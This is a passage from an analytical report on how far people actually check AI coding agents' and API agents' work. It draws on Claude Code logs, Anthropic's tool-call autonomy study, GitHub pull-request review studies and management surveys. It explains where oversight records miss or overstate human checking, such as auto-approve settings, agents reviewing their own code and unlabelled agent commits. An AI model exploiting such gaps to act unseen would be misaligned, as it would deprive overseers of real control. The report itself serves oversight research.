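| Full auto-approve rose from roughly 20% to over 40% | Sessions | Users with fewer than 50 sessions compared with users at 750 sessions; all signed up after 19 September 2025 |
| Interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% | Turns | Users with around 10 sessions compared with more experienced users; all signed up after 19 September 2025 |
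| Human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 | Average number per session | Anthropic's own staff, August to December 2025 |

None of these is a validation rate. If experienced users turned on full auto-approve in about 40% of their sessions, they didn't necessarily check the work in the other 60%, where saved rules may have let most calls through, as they did for the hotel developer.

Anthropic interprets the first two findings as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve actions one at a time, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or the agent needs redirecting. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters. It therefore argues against requiring people to approve every action, which it thinks would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.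 Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its data are consistent with it.

The interruption data are also consistent with less monitoring than Anthropic suggests. A new user who dislikes a command can click "No" at the prompt, but a user on auto-approve sees no prompt and has to interrupt instead. Switching to auto-approve would therefore lead to some rise in interruptions even if people objected no more often than before. Only 32% of interruptions overall supplied missing context or corrections. If that share also held for experienced users, about 3% of their turns would include such an interruption. For the roughly 91% of their turns without any interruption, the data can't show whether the user was watching.

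How closely a person can watch an agent depends partly on how long each turn lasts. The median turn took around 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow on screen. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025. This threshold rose to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Few people are likely to watch an agent continuously for 45 minutes.

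Anthropic gives several caveats. Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default at the time (Anthropic has since replaced this with an automated check on several plans), so some users may have always wanted auto-approve and turned it on once they found the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate may be levelling off among the most experienced users, but there are too few of them to be sure. Software is unusually easy to oversee because people can test it and compare versions before release, so the same shift could be slower in other fields.

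Selection may also affect the comparison. The study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five sessions a day. These people are probably not typical new users, and they may have been more inclined to use auto-approve from the start. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show that individual users change their habits with experience.

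Interventions per session fell among Anthropic's staff, while interruptions per turn rose among the public. These trends don't necessarily conflict, because the units differ. If the average staff session had shrunk from 60 turns to 30, for example, the fall from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 would be a rise from 9 per 100 turns to 11. Staff may also have intervened less because there was less to correct. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months.

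Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

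### What the logs leave out

The hotel developer dismissed the prompt at call 12 because she wanted to read the whole change before it left her computer. She compared the old and new versions in her code editor, tried a few bookings on a test copy of the website and then uploaded the change herself. The next day, a colleague reviewed it line by line. These were the most thorough checks anyone made of the agent's work, but their only trace in Claude Code's log is a `user_abort`, which the analyst left out of the rate.

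Reading without clicking is just as hard to detect. The developer may have followed every step on screen and found nothing to object to. Claude Code measures active time, which includes reading responses, according to Anthropic's guide. But the guide also defines the user's share of that time as keyboard interactions, so the metric may miss reading done without typing. Even if it counted all her reading, the total wouldn't show which tool calls she had read about.

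The log may also not show who did the checking. When people use Claude in a shared channel through the Claude Tag feature, the agent works under the organisation's shared identity, and Anthropic warns firms not to rely on the user fields to find out who invoked it. An analyst would need another source to establish whether an authorised person approved an action.

Some sessions may be missing from the logs. Codex exports logs to the firm only if someone turns the export on, and a developer can switch off parts of Claude Code's export unless the firm has locked those settings. If careful developers are more or less likely than others to have the export on, the firm's measured rate of checking will be skewed.

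Most of these gaps make the logged rate lower than the true rate of human checking, but approvals that people click without reading raise it. A firm therefore can't treat the logged rate as either a minimum or a maximum.

A firm can find some of the checks missing from the agent's logs by linking them to its code review records. With detailed logging on, Claude Code records the identifier of each commit that it makes from the command line. The analyst can look up that identifier in the firm's code review system and see whether anyone approved the change. For the hotel's booking fix, she would find the colleague's review from the next day. The rate by tool call would still be 33%, but the rate by finished change would be 100%.

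## How does a model provider estimate human involvement in its customers' agents?

Many firms build their own agents on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. Their software sends requests to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The provider can therefore observe agents at thousands of firms. But it sees only what reaches its model, and has to infer from the text of each request whether a person was involved.

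### What reaches the provider

Suppose a letting agency builds an agent on Claude to arrange repairs, and a tenant writes that the boiler has broken. The agency's software sends Claude the tenant's message, a list of tools and a system prompt containing the agency's standing instructions. Claude replies with a tool call to look up the tenancy. The software runs the lookup and sends a second request with everything so far plus the result. Claude replies with a call to book a plumber for £180.

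The agency requires a manager to approve bookings, so its software holds the call and messages her phone. Once she approves it, the software books the plumber and tells Claude in a third request that the booking went through. Anthropic has received three requests, and none of them has to mention the manager.

The optional request for permission commonly comes after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes this order, and Ably's *Guide* shows developers how to build the permission step into their own code.

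Anthropic has more information about some agents. LatticeFlow describes a test for Claude managed agents that reads each tool's permission policy through Anthropic's API. However, a policy can't show whether the approver looked at anything.

Knowing which tools an agent has doesn't help much either. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how its system is configured, not on its tools. Two letting agencies could give their agents the same booking tool, but only one might require a manager's approval.

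Anthropic also has no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions. The letting agency's second request repeats the first, but matching requests by their shared history doesn't always work, because an agent's software can shorten the history to save money or hand part of the job to a second agent that starts a new history.

### How Anthropic labelled a million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study avoids the problem by treating each tool call separately. For the API half of the study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API from late 2025 to early 2026. It then had Claude read each call in context, including the system prompt and the conversation up to that point.

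Claude estimated whether a human was involved, how complex the task was, whether the agent had safeguards and whether the action could be undone. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Each question allowed an opt-out answer such as "not inferable". An appendix to the study contains the exact definitions and the classification prompt.

If the context ends at the tool call, Claude can't see the manager's later approval of the £180 booking. Claude could still infer her involvement from a note in the system prompt that a manager approves all bookings, or from her answer to an earlier request in the history. Without such a clue, it might label the call as having no human involved, or count the tenant, who wrote the complaint but isn't overseeing the agent.

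Because of privacy constraints, Anthropic's staff cannot read the sampled calls to check the labels. They validated the method by hand against internal data where they could.

### What the study found

All the figures below are shares of tool calls, and all are Claude's estimates.

| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| A human appears to be in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard | 80% |
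| The action appears to be irreversible | 0.8% |
| A human is involved, on tasks of minimal complexity | 87% |
| A human is involved, on tasks of high complexity | 67% |

The 73% is a rate of human involvement, not a validation rate, and for agents that take many steps per instruction, it can depend heavily on how involvement is defined. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) analyses production logs from several AI products. In a research product, the application itself issued over 89% of the model calls that the study could classify, and users issued the rest. If involvement required a new user message before each call, the rate for that product would be below 11%. If it only required that a person had asked for the research, the rate could be close to 100%. The study could measure who issued the calls because the product's logs included a counter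 for user turns. Another product had no usable counter, so access to logs doesn't guarantee that this can be measured.

The 80% counts tool calls from agents that have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. An agent that can read a database but not change it has a safeguard even if nobody looks at its work. The figure also includes calls that the safeguard didn't affect. If the letting agency's agent needs approval only for bookings, its tenancy lookups still count. In a note, Anthropic calls 80% an upper bound on the share of tool calls with direct human oversight. The 73% is a tighter limit, since it at least refers to people.

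About 8,000 calls in the sample are irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude found no sign of a human in up to 270,000 calls, so we can't tell from the overall figures whether people were involved in all, some or none of the irreversible actions.

The 0.8% is also sensitive to labelling errors because irreversible actions are rare. If Claude mislabelled 0.8% of reversible actions as irreversible, those errors alone would produce nearly the whole figure. If it recognised only half of the irreversible actions and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 1.6%. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on the customer's systems. For example, a deleted record is recoverable if the firm keeps backups, which the request may not mention.

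The study's average scores varied between groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. It also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so the results could miss an unusual deployment that was both risky and unsupervised.

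Anthropic offers two explanations for why people are less involved in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. One is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The other is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who gave the agent more independence in Claude Code. Anthropic can't measure users' experience on the API, so the second explanation is a guess based on Claude Code.

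### Correcting for wrong labels

In the manual validation, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates an upper bound. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* omits this warning and reports the 87% and 67% as rates of "human oversight", which makes the estimates sound more certain than they are and overstates how far they measure checking.

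If every "no human" label is right, the correction is simple:

corrected share = share labelled "human" × share of "human" labels that are right

The table applies it with two illustrative error rates, which are not Anthropic's results.

| | As published | If 90% of "human" labels are right | If 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 73% | 66% | 58% |
| Minimal-complexity tasks | 87% | 78% | 70% |
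| High-complexity tasks | 67% | 60% | 54% |

If 2% of the "no human" labels were wrong, correcting them would raise the overall estimate of human involvement by only about half a percentage point.

The gap between simple and complex tasks shrinks from 20 points to 16 in the last column. Wrong labels could explain the whole gap only if they were much more common on simple tasks. For example, the two rates would be equal if 77% of the "human" labels were right on simple tasks and 100% on complex ones. That seems unlikely, though a short request to edit one line of code may well give Claude less evidence about who is involved than a long history does.

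Researchers often use a different formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out for any share that a model has estimated by labelling cases:

corrected share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of calls with a human that Claude labels "human", and specificity is the proportion of calls without one that it labels "no human". If sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 80%, the 73% becomes 0.53 ÷ 0.80, or 66%. An accuracy of 80% gave 58% in the table because that accuracy is a proportion of the calls Claude labelled "human", whereas specificity is a proportion of the calls that truly had no human. Anyone who publishes a classifier's error rate should say which calls it is a proportion of.

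The distinction matters most when the validation data differ from the data under study. Suppose Claude correctly labels every call that involves a human but also labels 20% of the others "human". In an internal sample where 900 of 1,000 calls involve a human, it would label 920 calls "human", and 98% of those labels would be right. If only 500 of 1,000 customer calls involved a human, it would label 600 "human", and 83% of those labels would be right. An analyst who applied the internal sample's 98% to the customers' calls would correct the customers' rate from 60% to 59%, although the true rate was 50%.

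Specificity avoids this problem, but it can also change if customers' calls are harder to judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses a language model to label online content, recommends estimating the error rates on cases sampled the same way as the main data. To do this for API traffic, someone would have to read customers' calls, which Anthropic's privacy rules don't allow.

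The error rate also has to use the same unit as the figure it corrects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that looks for defects in the work of agents handling transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the defect patterns, but correcting the reported share of faulty turns would require its detection rate for turns. If the pattern rate is used instead, a reported defect rate of 10% could imply a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, which the study treats as a rough illustration. Likewise, an error rate for whole sessions wouldn't be a sound basis for correcting Anthropic's 73%.

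Anthropic's later experience suggests that these problems arise in practice. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside research groups use its privacy-preserving analysis tool to put questions to Claude about large samples of conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Nobody could read the Claude conversations, so the errors were hard to catch.

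Anthropic withheld one set of results entirely because staff strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The appendix also warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when it has little to go on, unless the researcher provides an option such as "n/a". The autonomy study provided one, which should have reduced forced guesses, but a model can fail to use the option when it should.

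Claude's labels can be quite accurate. In its later study of Claude Code, Anthropic checked them against telemetry, an independent record, and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This doesn't show that the "human" labels on the API are as accurate, because it is harder to judge whether a person was involved than whether code changed, and the API gives Anthropic no equivalent record of what people did.

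### Human checks that the provider can't see

Wrong "human" labels make the 73% too high, but the figure also misses checks that happen outside the requests. Anthropic acknowledges that people may later review the work of an agent that seems to act alone. The letting agency's manager might read every booking at the end of the day, or a programmer might review an agent's code before it becomes part of a product, without sending anything to Claude.

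To include these checks, an analyst would need one more figure:

share with any human involvement = s + (1 − s) × h

Here s is the share of calls whose requests show human involvement, corrected for wrong labels, and h is the share of the remaining calls that people check elsewhere. If 90% of the "human" labels are right, s is 66%, and h would have to be about 21% to bring the total back to 73%. If 80% are right, h would have to be about 35%. If people checked more than that, the total would exceed Anthropic's "upper bound", so the bound applies only to the involvement that Claude could infer from the requests.

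Nobody can estimate h from API traffic alone. It could be substantial, because nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where review before release is common. Researchers need records from customers to measure it. Jellyfish Research, for example, combines Claude Code telemetry with data from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code.

Tests can also skew the estimate, because Anthropic's classifications don't separate them from real work. An automated security test may run without a person, which lowers the measured rate of human involvement even though no customer's work went unchecked. A test in which a language model plays the user could raise the rate if Claude mistakes the simulated user for a person. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests.

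### Why long jobs count for more

Anthropic sampled tool calls, so a sampled call was 16 times as likely to come from a particular job with 80 calls as from one with five. Suppose customers run 20 coding jobs with 80 calls each and 80 customer enquiries with five calls each. Coding would make up 20% of the jobs but 80% of the calls (1,600 of 2,000).

| Human involvement in coding calls | Human involvement in enquiry calls | Rate across all calls | Average rate per job |
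|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 72% | 48% |
| 40% | 80% | 48% | 72% |

Sampling by tool call can therefore make the rate higher or lower than an average across jobs, depending on whether people are more involved in long jobs or short ones. Anthropic can't reweight its sample by job because it doesn't know which calls belong to the same job.

For the same reason, the 73% is a poor guide to any particular line of business. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few per cent of the calls. If customer service made up 3% of calls and its rate of human involvement fell from 70% to 20%, the overall rate would fall by only 1.5 points. By contrast, if one very large customer produced 10% of all calls and stopped involving people in any of them, the overall rate could fall by up to ten points, even if every other customer carried on as before.

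### Earlier and later figures from Anthropic

The 73% and the high rate of automation in an earlier Anthropic report on API traffic can both be true. Landymore, in *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI's Effects on Job Market* (2025), writes that 77% of businesses using Claude showed signs of automation, such as delegating a full task. The 77% may be a share of usage instead, since he gives the 12% for uses such as learning or asking for feedback as a share of usage. In either case, a person who delegates a whole task and then reads the result has both automated the work and validated it.

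Readers could easily confuse the 73% with a figure from one of the outside research projects that Anthropic described in August 2026. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic reports that people set the direction while Claude assisted in nearly three-quarters of them, and that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word.

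Adapting the output is better evidence of validation than being "in the loop", because people generally have to read a text before they can change it. But the unit of analysis is a conversation with Claude, which almost by definition has a person present. The sample covered users on free and individual paid plans and excluded API, Team and Enterprise customers, so it can't show whether human involvement in firms' own agents has changed since the autonomy study.

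## What do public code repositories show about who reviews agents' changes?

Anyone can open a public project on GitHub and see who proposed a change, who commented on it and whether it was accepted. Researchers can therefore apply one definition of review to thousands of projects, and other researchers can check their counts. Outsiders cannot check most figures based on product logs and API traffic, because those records belong to companies.

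Studies of public code repositories usually count pull requests. Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a time-zone bug in a free calendar library. Codex writes the fix and opens a pull request from the developer's account. CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews code, comments on a variable name. One of the library's maintainers then reads every line, finds nothing wrong and merges the change without writing anything. She has validated the agent's work, but the public record shows only CodeRabbit's review.

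### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Many of the published studies use the same dataset, which *AIDev* (2026) describes. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents wrote in 116,211 repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) up to 1 August 2025. Research on review mostly uses a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex wrote 21,799 (65%) of the pull requests in this smaller set, and Claude Code wrote 459. Any average across the set therefore mainly reflects how people handled Codex's pull requests in mid-2025.

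Researchers identify agents' pull requests by the marks the agents leave. Some agents have their own accounts. Others start the name of the branch (a working copy of the code) with "codex/", for example, or add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to the description. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), pull requests from Claude Code and Codex, and most of those from Cursor, come from the developer's own account. To identify these, researchers depend on marks that a developer can delete.

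*Agent or Human?* (2026) advises treating counts of agents' work as lower bounds and reading the label "human" to mean only that nobody found evidence of an agent. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled human in AIDev disclose an agent's help in their own text. Stricter rules for identifying agents' work avoid false matches but shrink the sample. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) excluded 38% of its 4.6 million candidates, nearly always because a branch name was the only evidence of an agent.

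Some of the agents' work never goes through a pull request. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents in commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. A count based on pull requests missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters they found through commits. Some of those adopters may have opened pull requests that the count didn't recognise, but others probably added the agent's code directly to the project without one. Review rates based on pull requests exclude that code, so they may well overstate the share of agent-written public code that people review.

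### Who reviewed 33,596 pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by type of reviewer. It analyses the 33,596 pull requests in popular repositories and counts a pull request as reviewed if a person or an agent left at least one review comment on it. Approval without a comment does not count as a review.

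| Reviews on record | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| Total | 33,596 | 100% |

The first two rows add up to 28,246 pull requests (84%) with no human review on record. The other two add up to 5,350 (15.9%) with some human participation.

The paper's text gives 40.34% as the share of reviewed pull requests that were reviewed by both people and agents. The correct figure is 31.1% (4,034 of 12,975), as in the paper's table. The wrong percentage has the same digits as the count, so it is probably a slip. It doesn't affect the 84% and 15.9%, which come directly from the counts.

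*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) misquotes the study as finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. In the study, 61.4% have no record of any review, and 84% have no record of human review.

The 15.9% is a rate of human involvement, which includes comments with little or no checking. Of the 11,118 comments that people left, 28% gave an agent an instruction, such as telling CodeRabbit to fix a formatting error, and 7% dealt with automated systems. Duma and colleagues class the remaining 65% as direct human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). They tried to separate such remarks from real evaluation but found the boundary too unstable.

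In the repositories where the dataset has both agents' and humans' pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', so the 15.9% looks less like neglect of agents' work in particular. In the remaining repositories, the counts imply a rate of only about 10% for agents' pull requests (2,454 out of 23,980). How often people review an agent's work therefore seems to depend heavily on the project.

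Within the shared repositories, the kind of participation did differ between agents' and human-written pull requests. Among reviewed pull requests, 25% of those written by people had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

### When the reviewer is another agent

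In the May 2026 study, 38.6% of the pull requests had at least one review, and 15.9% had a review by a person. Counting only people's reviews requires working out which accounts belong to people, and account names are not enough to tell. Duma and colleagues found 588 comments on agents' pull requests from automated accounts that GitHub listed as ordinary users. Some agents also post from a person's account and identify themselves only in the text.

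Estimates of how often agents review ag
ents' work vary just as much. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found reviews by at least one of 12 AI products on 248,641 (8.8%) of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, using records from January 2024 to April 2026. Usually, the same product had written and reviewed the code. In the May 2026 study, the equivalent share is 35% (11,659 out of 33,596). That study covers only popular repositories, which may be more likely to install review tools, while the 8.8% excludes reviews without a recognisable signature. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't count reviews by people, so pull requests with an AI review may also have had a human one.

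Counting only formal approvals can exclude pull requests that only AI tools reviewed, but it can also miss many that people reviewed. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and people often only comment. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from AIDev that had review comments. AI tools were the only reviewers of 281, and they only commented. A count of approvals would have excluded all 281, but it would have left just 129 pull requests, or 4% of the sample.

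It is also hard to tell from the outcomes of those 281 cases whether a person checked the changes. Projects merged 127 of them (45%), compared with 68% of the pull requests on which only people had commented. Someone may have read each merged change before accepting it, or an automated rule may have merged some of them.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares comments with approvals for changes meant to make software faster, in five repositories where nearly all the agents' pull requests came from Devin. An account other than the author's reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' pull requests, but approved only 35%. For human-written pull requests, the figures were 95% and 53%. Projects merged 61% of the human-written pull requests that had no approval, and the author usually did the merging. A rate based on approvals therefore depends partly on who has permission to merge.

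How a developer's review appears in the repository also depends on which agent they used. Devin usually opens pull requests from its own account, so an approval from the developer who gave it the task comes from a second account. Codex uses the developer's account, so the same developer would appear to be commenting on their own work.

### A share of repositories or a share of pull requests?

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues followed review over a longer period in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (July 2026). They sampled 3,000 public repositories with at least ten stars and at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person, and retrieved the full histories of 2,860. Their main measure is whether a merged pull request had any human review.

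| Measure of agents' merged pull requests | Mid-2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories that merged all of them without human review | 34% (May) | 13% |
| Pull requests merged without human review | Over 50% | About 12% |
| Share merged without human review in the median repository | Near 0% | Near 0% |

For human-written pull requests, the share merged without review stayed at around 14%.

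The rows differ because a few busy repositories can produce most of the pull requests. Suppose nine repositories each merge ten of an agent's pull requests, all reviewed by people, while a tenth merges 110 with no human review. Then 110 of the 200 pull requests, or 55%, had no human review. But only one repository in ten merged pull requests without human review, and the median repository's unreviewed share is zero.

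If the tenth repository then reviewed a single pull request, the share of repositories merging everything unreviewed would fall from 10% to zero, but the share of unreviewed pull requests would barely change. The 13% in the table is therefore a reasonable measure of how many projects merged all of an agent's work unreviewed, but it doesn't mean that the other 87% reviewed everything. The share of pull requests is a better measure of how much of the agents' work had a human review on record.

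The share of agents' changes that goes unreviewed also varies by type of change. Projects that merged some pull requests without review left 69% of agents' tests unreviewed, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose which of the agents' changes to review by how risky they seem. At these rates, a project would leave 47% of its agents' changes unreviewed if half were tests and half were bug fixes, but 29% if one in ten were tests and the rest were bug fixes, even though it reviewed each type at the same rate in both cases.

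The 84% in the May 2026 study and the 12% here also come from different samples of repositories. The 84% covers pull requests up to mid-2025, whether or not the project accepted them, while the 12% covers only merged ones in February 2026.

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. These figures are averages over the whole period, with each project weighted equally, so the share without review is much higher than the 12% for the final month.

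| People who reviewed the merged pull request | Agents' work | Humans' work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only its author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "author" of an agent's pull request is generally the developer who set the agent to work. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer of the agent's code, 65.5% of the agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of the humans'. If the developer counts as the author, the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. A validation rate should count the developer's own review, provided they examined the code, because validation requires a person but not necessarily a second one. A firm that requires a colleague's approval would want the 25.4% figure.

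In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agents' pull requests in AIDev. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Average comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably growing less attentive, but they had no measure of code quality, so the agents may have improved instead. Agarwal and colleagues present this as the opposite of their own trend, but the two findings are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues' finding concerns how many pull requests people review, while Yu and colleagues' concerns what people do in each review.

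### Changes between submission and merging

Researchers can look for signs that a person's review changed the code, instead of counting comments. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected by hand 364 merged pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. In 288 of them (79.1%), they saw no sign that the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback or that a reviewer had changed the code directly. In 56 (15.4%), they saw one or the other, split evenly at 28 each. The evidence for the other 20 was missing or unclear.

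The 79.1% can include changes that someone checked, because a maintainer who reads a change closely and has no objections gives the agent nothing to revise. The 15.4% is closer to an edit rate, but it also depends on the mix of agents. People were visibly involved in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests but only one of 167 from Codex. Excluding Codex would raise the 15.4% to 28%.

The sample probably includes many pull requests on which nobody commented. Peralta and colleagues describe the pull requests they sampled from as human-reviewed, because they had removed those on which only bots commented. But this removed just 11% of the original set, whereas 84% of the pull requests in the May 2026 study had no human comments.

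An earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler test, counting a merged pull request as accepted without revision if it contained a single commit. It covered 567 pull requests that developers had created with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 475 of them, and 261 of those (54.9%) contained a single commit. For a matched set of human-written pull requests by the same developers, the figure was 58.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

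The number of commits in a pull request is weak evidence of whether a person checked the code. If there is only one, the developer may have corrected Claude's code before opening the pull request, or folded later corrections into the original commit. Later commits may also be the agent fixing its own mistakes. Pull requests with no later commits do not seem unusual, since most of the human-written ones in the comparison had none either.

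### Checks that leave no trace

The maintainer of the calendar library read every line of her pull request, but none of the studies' classifications would show this. The May 2026 study would count it as reviewed by agents only, and Agarwal and colleagues might well count it as having no human review. Peralta and colleagues would have dropped it from their sample because only a bot commented. Watanabe and colleagues would count it as accepted without revision.

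Duma and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both warn that people may check changes without leaving a trace on GitHub. A developer may test an agent's change on their own computer, or two maintainers may discuss it in a chat channel or a meeting. If people had checked a quarter of the pull requests with no human review on record, the 15.9% in the May 2026 study would rise to 37%. If they had checked half, it would rise to 58%. GitHub data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

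People often seem to reject pull requests without explaining why. Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 59 of the 92 rejections in their sample, and Peralta and colleagues found no reason for 117 of 353. Automated rules close some inactive pull requests, but a person probably decided many of these cases and saw no need to give a reason.

Researchers can find some of the missing involvement by using more of GitHub's records. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) counts people who reviewed, commented, changed the code or took other actions on a pull request. This count would probably include the calendar library's maintainer, because she merged the change. But it would also include someone who merged it without looking, so it covers more kinds of involvement without measuring validation any better.

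Public records contain little about how reviewers decide whether a pull request deserves their time. A maintainer may open one, judge it too vague to be worth reading and move on without leaving a record of that judgement. Surveys can fill part of this gap, which is partly why Rahman, Alam and colleagues questioned 239 software practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

### Public projects and private firms

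Public projects may be a poor guide to how firms check agents' work. Volunteers run many of them, sometimes alone, so there may be no one else to review changes. A firm can require a colleague's approval before any change merges, and may have to show auditors that it does. Such rules are less common in public projects. A study by Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement, so about 9% of the 1,000 repositories had such a requirement.

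The difference could also go the other way. Maintainers of public projects often receive changes from strangers, which gives them a reason to be careful, while an employee may approve a trusted colleague's change without checking it closely. Firms may also do more of their checking in conversation, which the repository doesn't record.

Private repositories don't necessarily hold better evidence. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, measured approvals by someone other than the pull request's author. The records couldn't show how closely reviewers had read the code, so the firm's two engineers were asked whether they read every changed line of the agents' pull requests. They were also asked whether they could tell when an agent had prepared a pull request that came from a colleague's account.

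## What do surveys measure when they report a validation rate?

Surveys can capture checks that leave no trace in a log or repository, and they can cover finance, customer service and other work that rarely appears in public records. But they measure what people say about checking, and most of the large ones are answered by managers, who may see little of the checking themselves.

Few of the published figures are validation rates. Most are shares of respondents who gave a particular answer about their firm.

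### The main surveys

Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), a survey of technology leaders, gives the figure that looks most like a validation rate. The consultancy McKinsey surveys a wider range of staff, and its March 2025 report, *The state of AI*, gives figures on how much AI-generated content firms review. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers the subject more briefly.

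Four more surveys of managers came out between June and December 2026. Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026) reports how many agents act without approval. Gillespie's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) presents a survey for Zapier, which makes software for automating work. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* covers a survey for the technology consultancy Avanade. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) announces results from the accounting and consulting firm's first survey on trust in agents.

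Other surveys went to people closer to the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers people who build agents. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers US workers in general, and Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers software developers and other professionals.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Unit of count | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
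|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynatrace | 919 leaders responsible for agents at firms with revenue of at least $100 million; November–December 2025 | Human verification of agents' decisions (exact question unpublished) | Decisions or respondents | 69% | Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software |
| McKinsey | 1,491 people in 101 countries; July 2024 | Share of AI-generated content that employees review before use | Respondents at firms using generative AI | 27% said all; a similar share said 20% or less | McKinsey |
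| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries; May–June 2026 | Whether the firm has determined how and when outputs need a human in the loop | Respondents at firms using AI | No figure for how much people check | McKinsey |
| Gravitee | 750 chief technology officers and vice-presidents of engineering in the US and UK; published June 2026 | Whether agents act without approvals | Agents | One third have no human in the loop | Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents |
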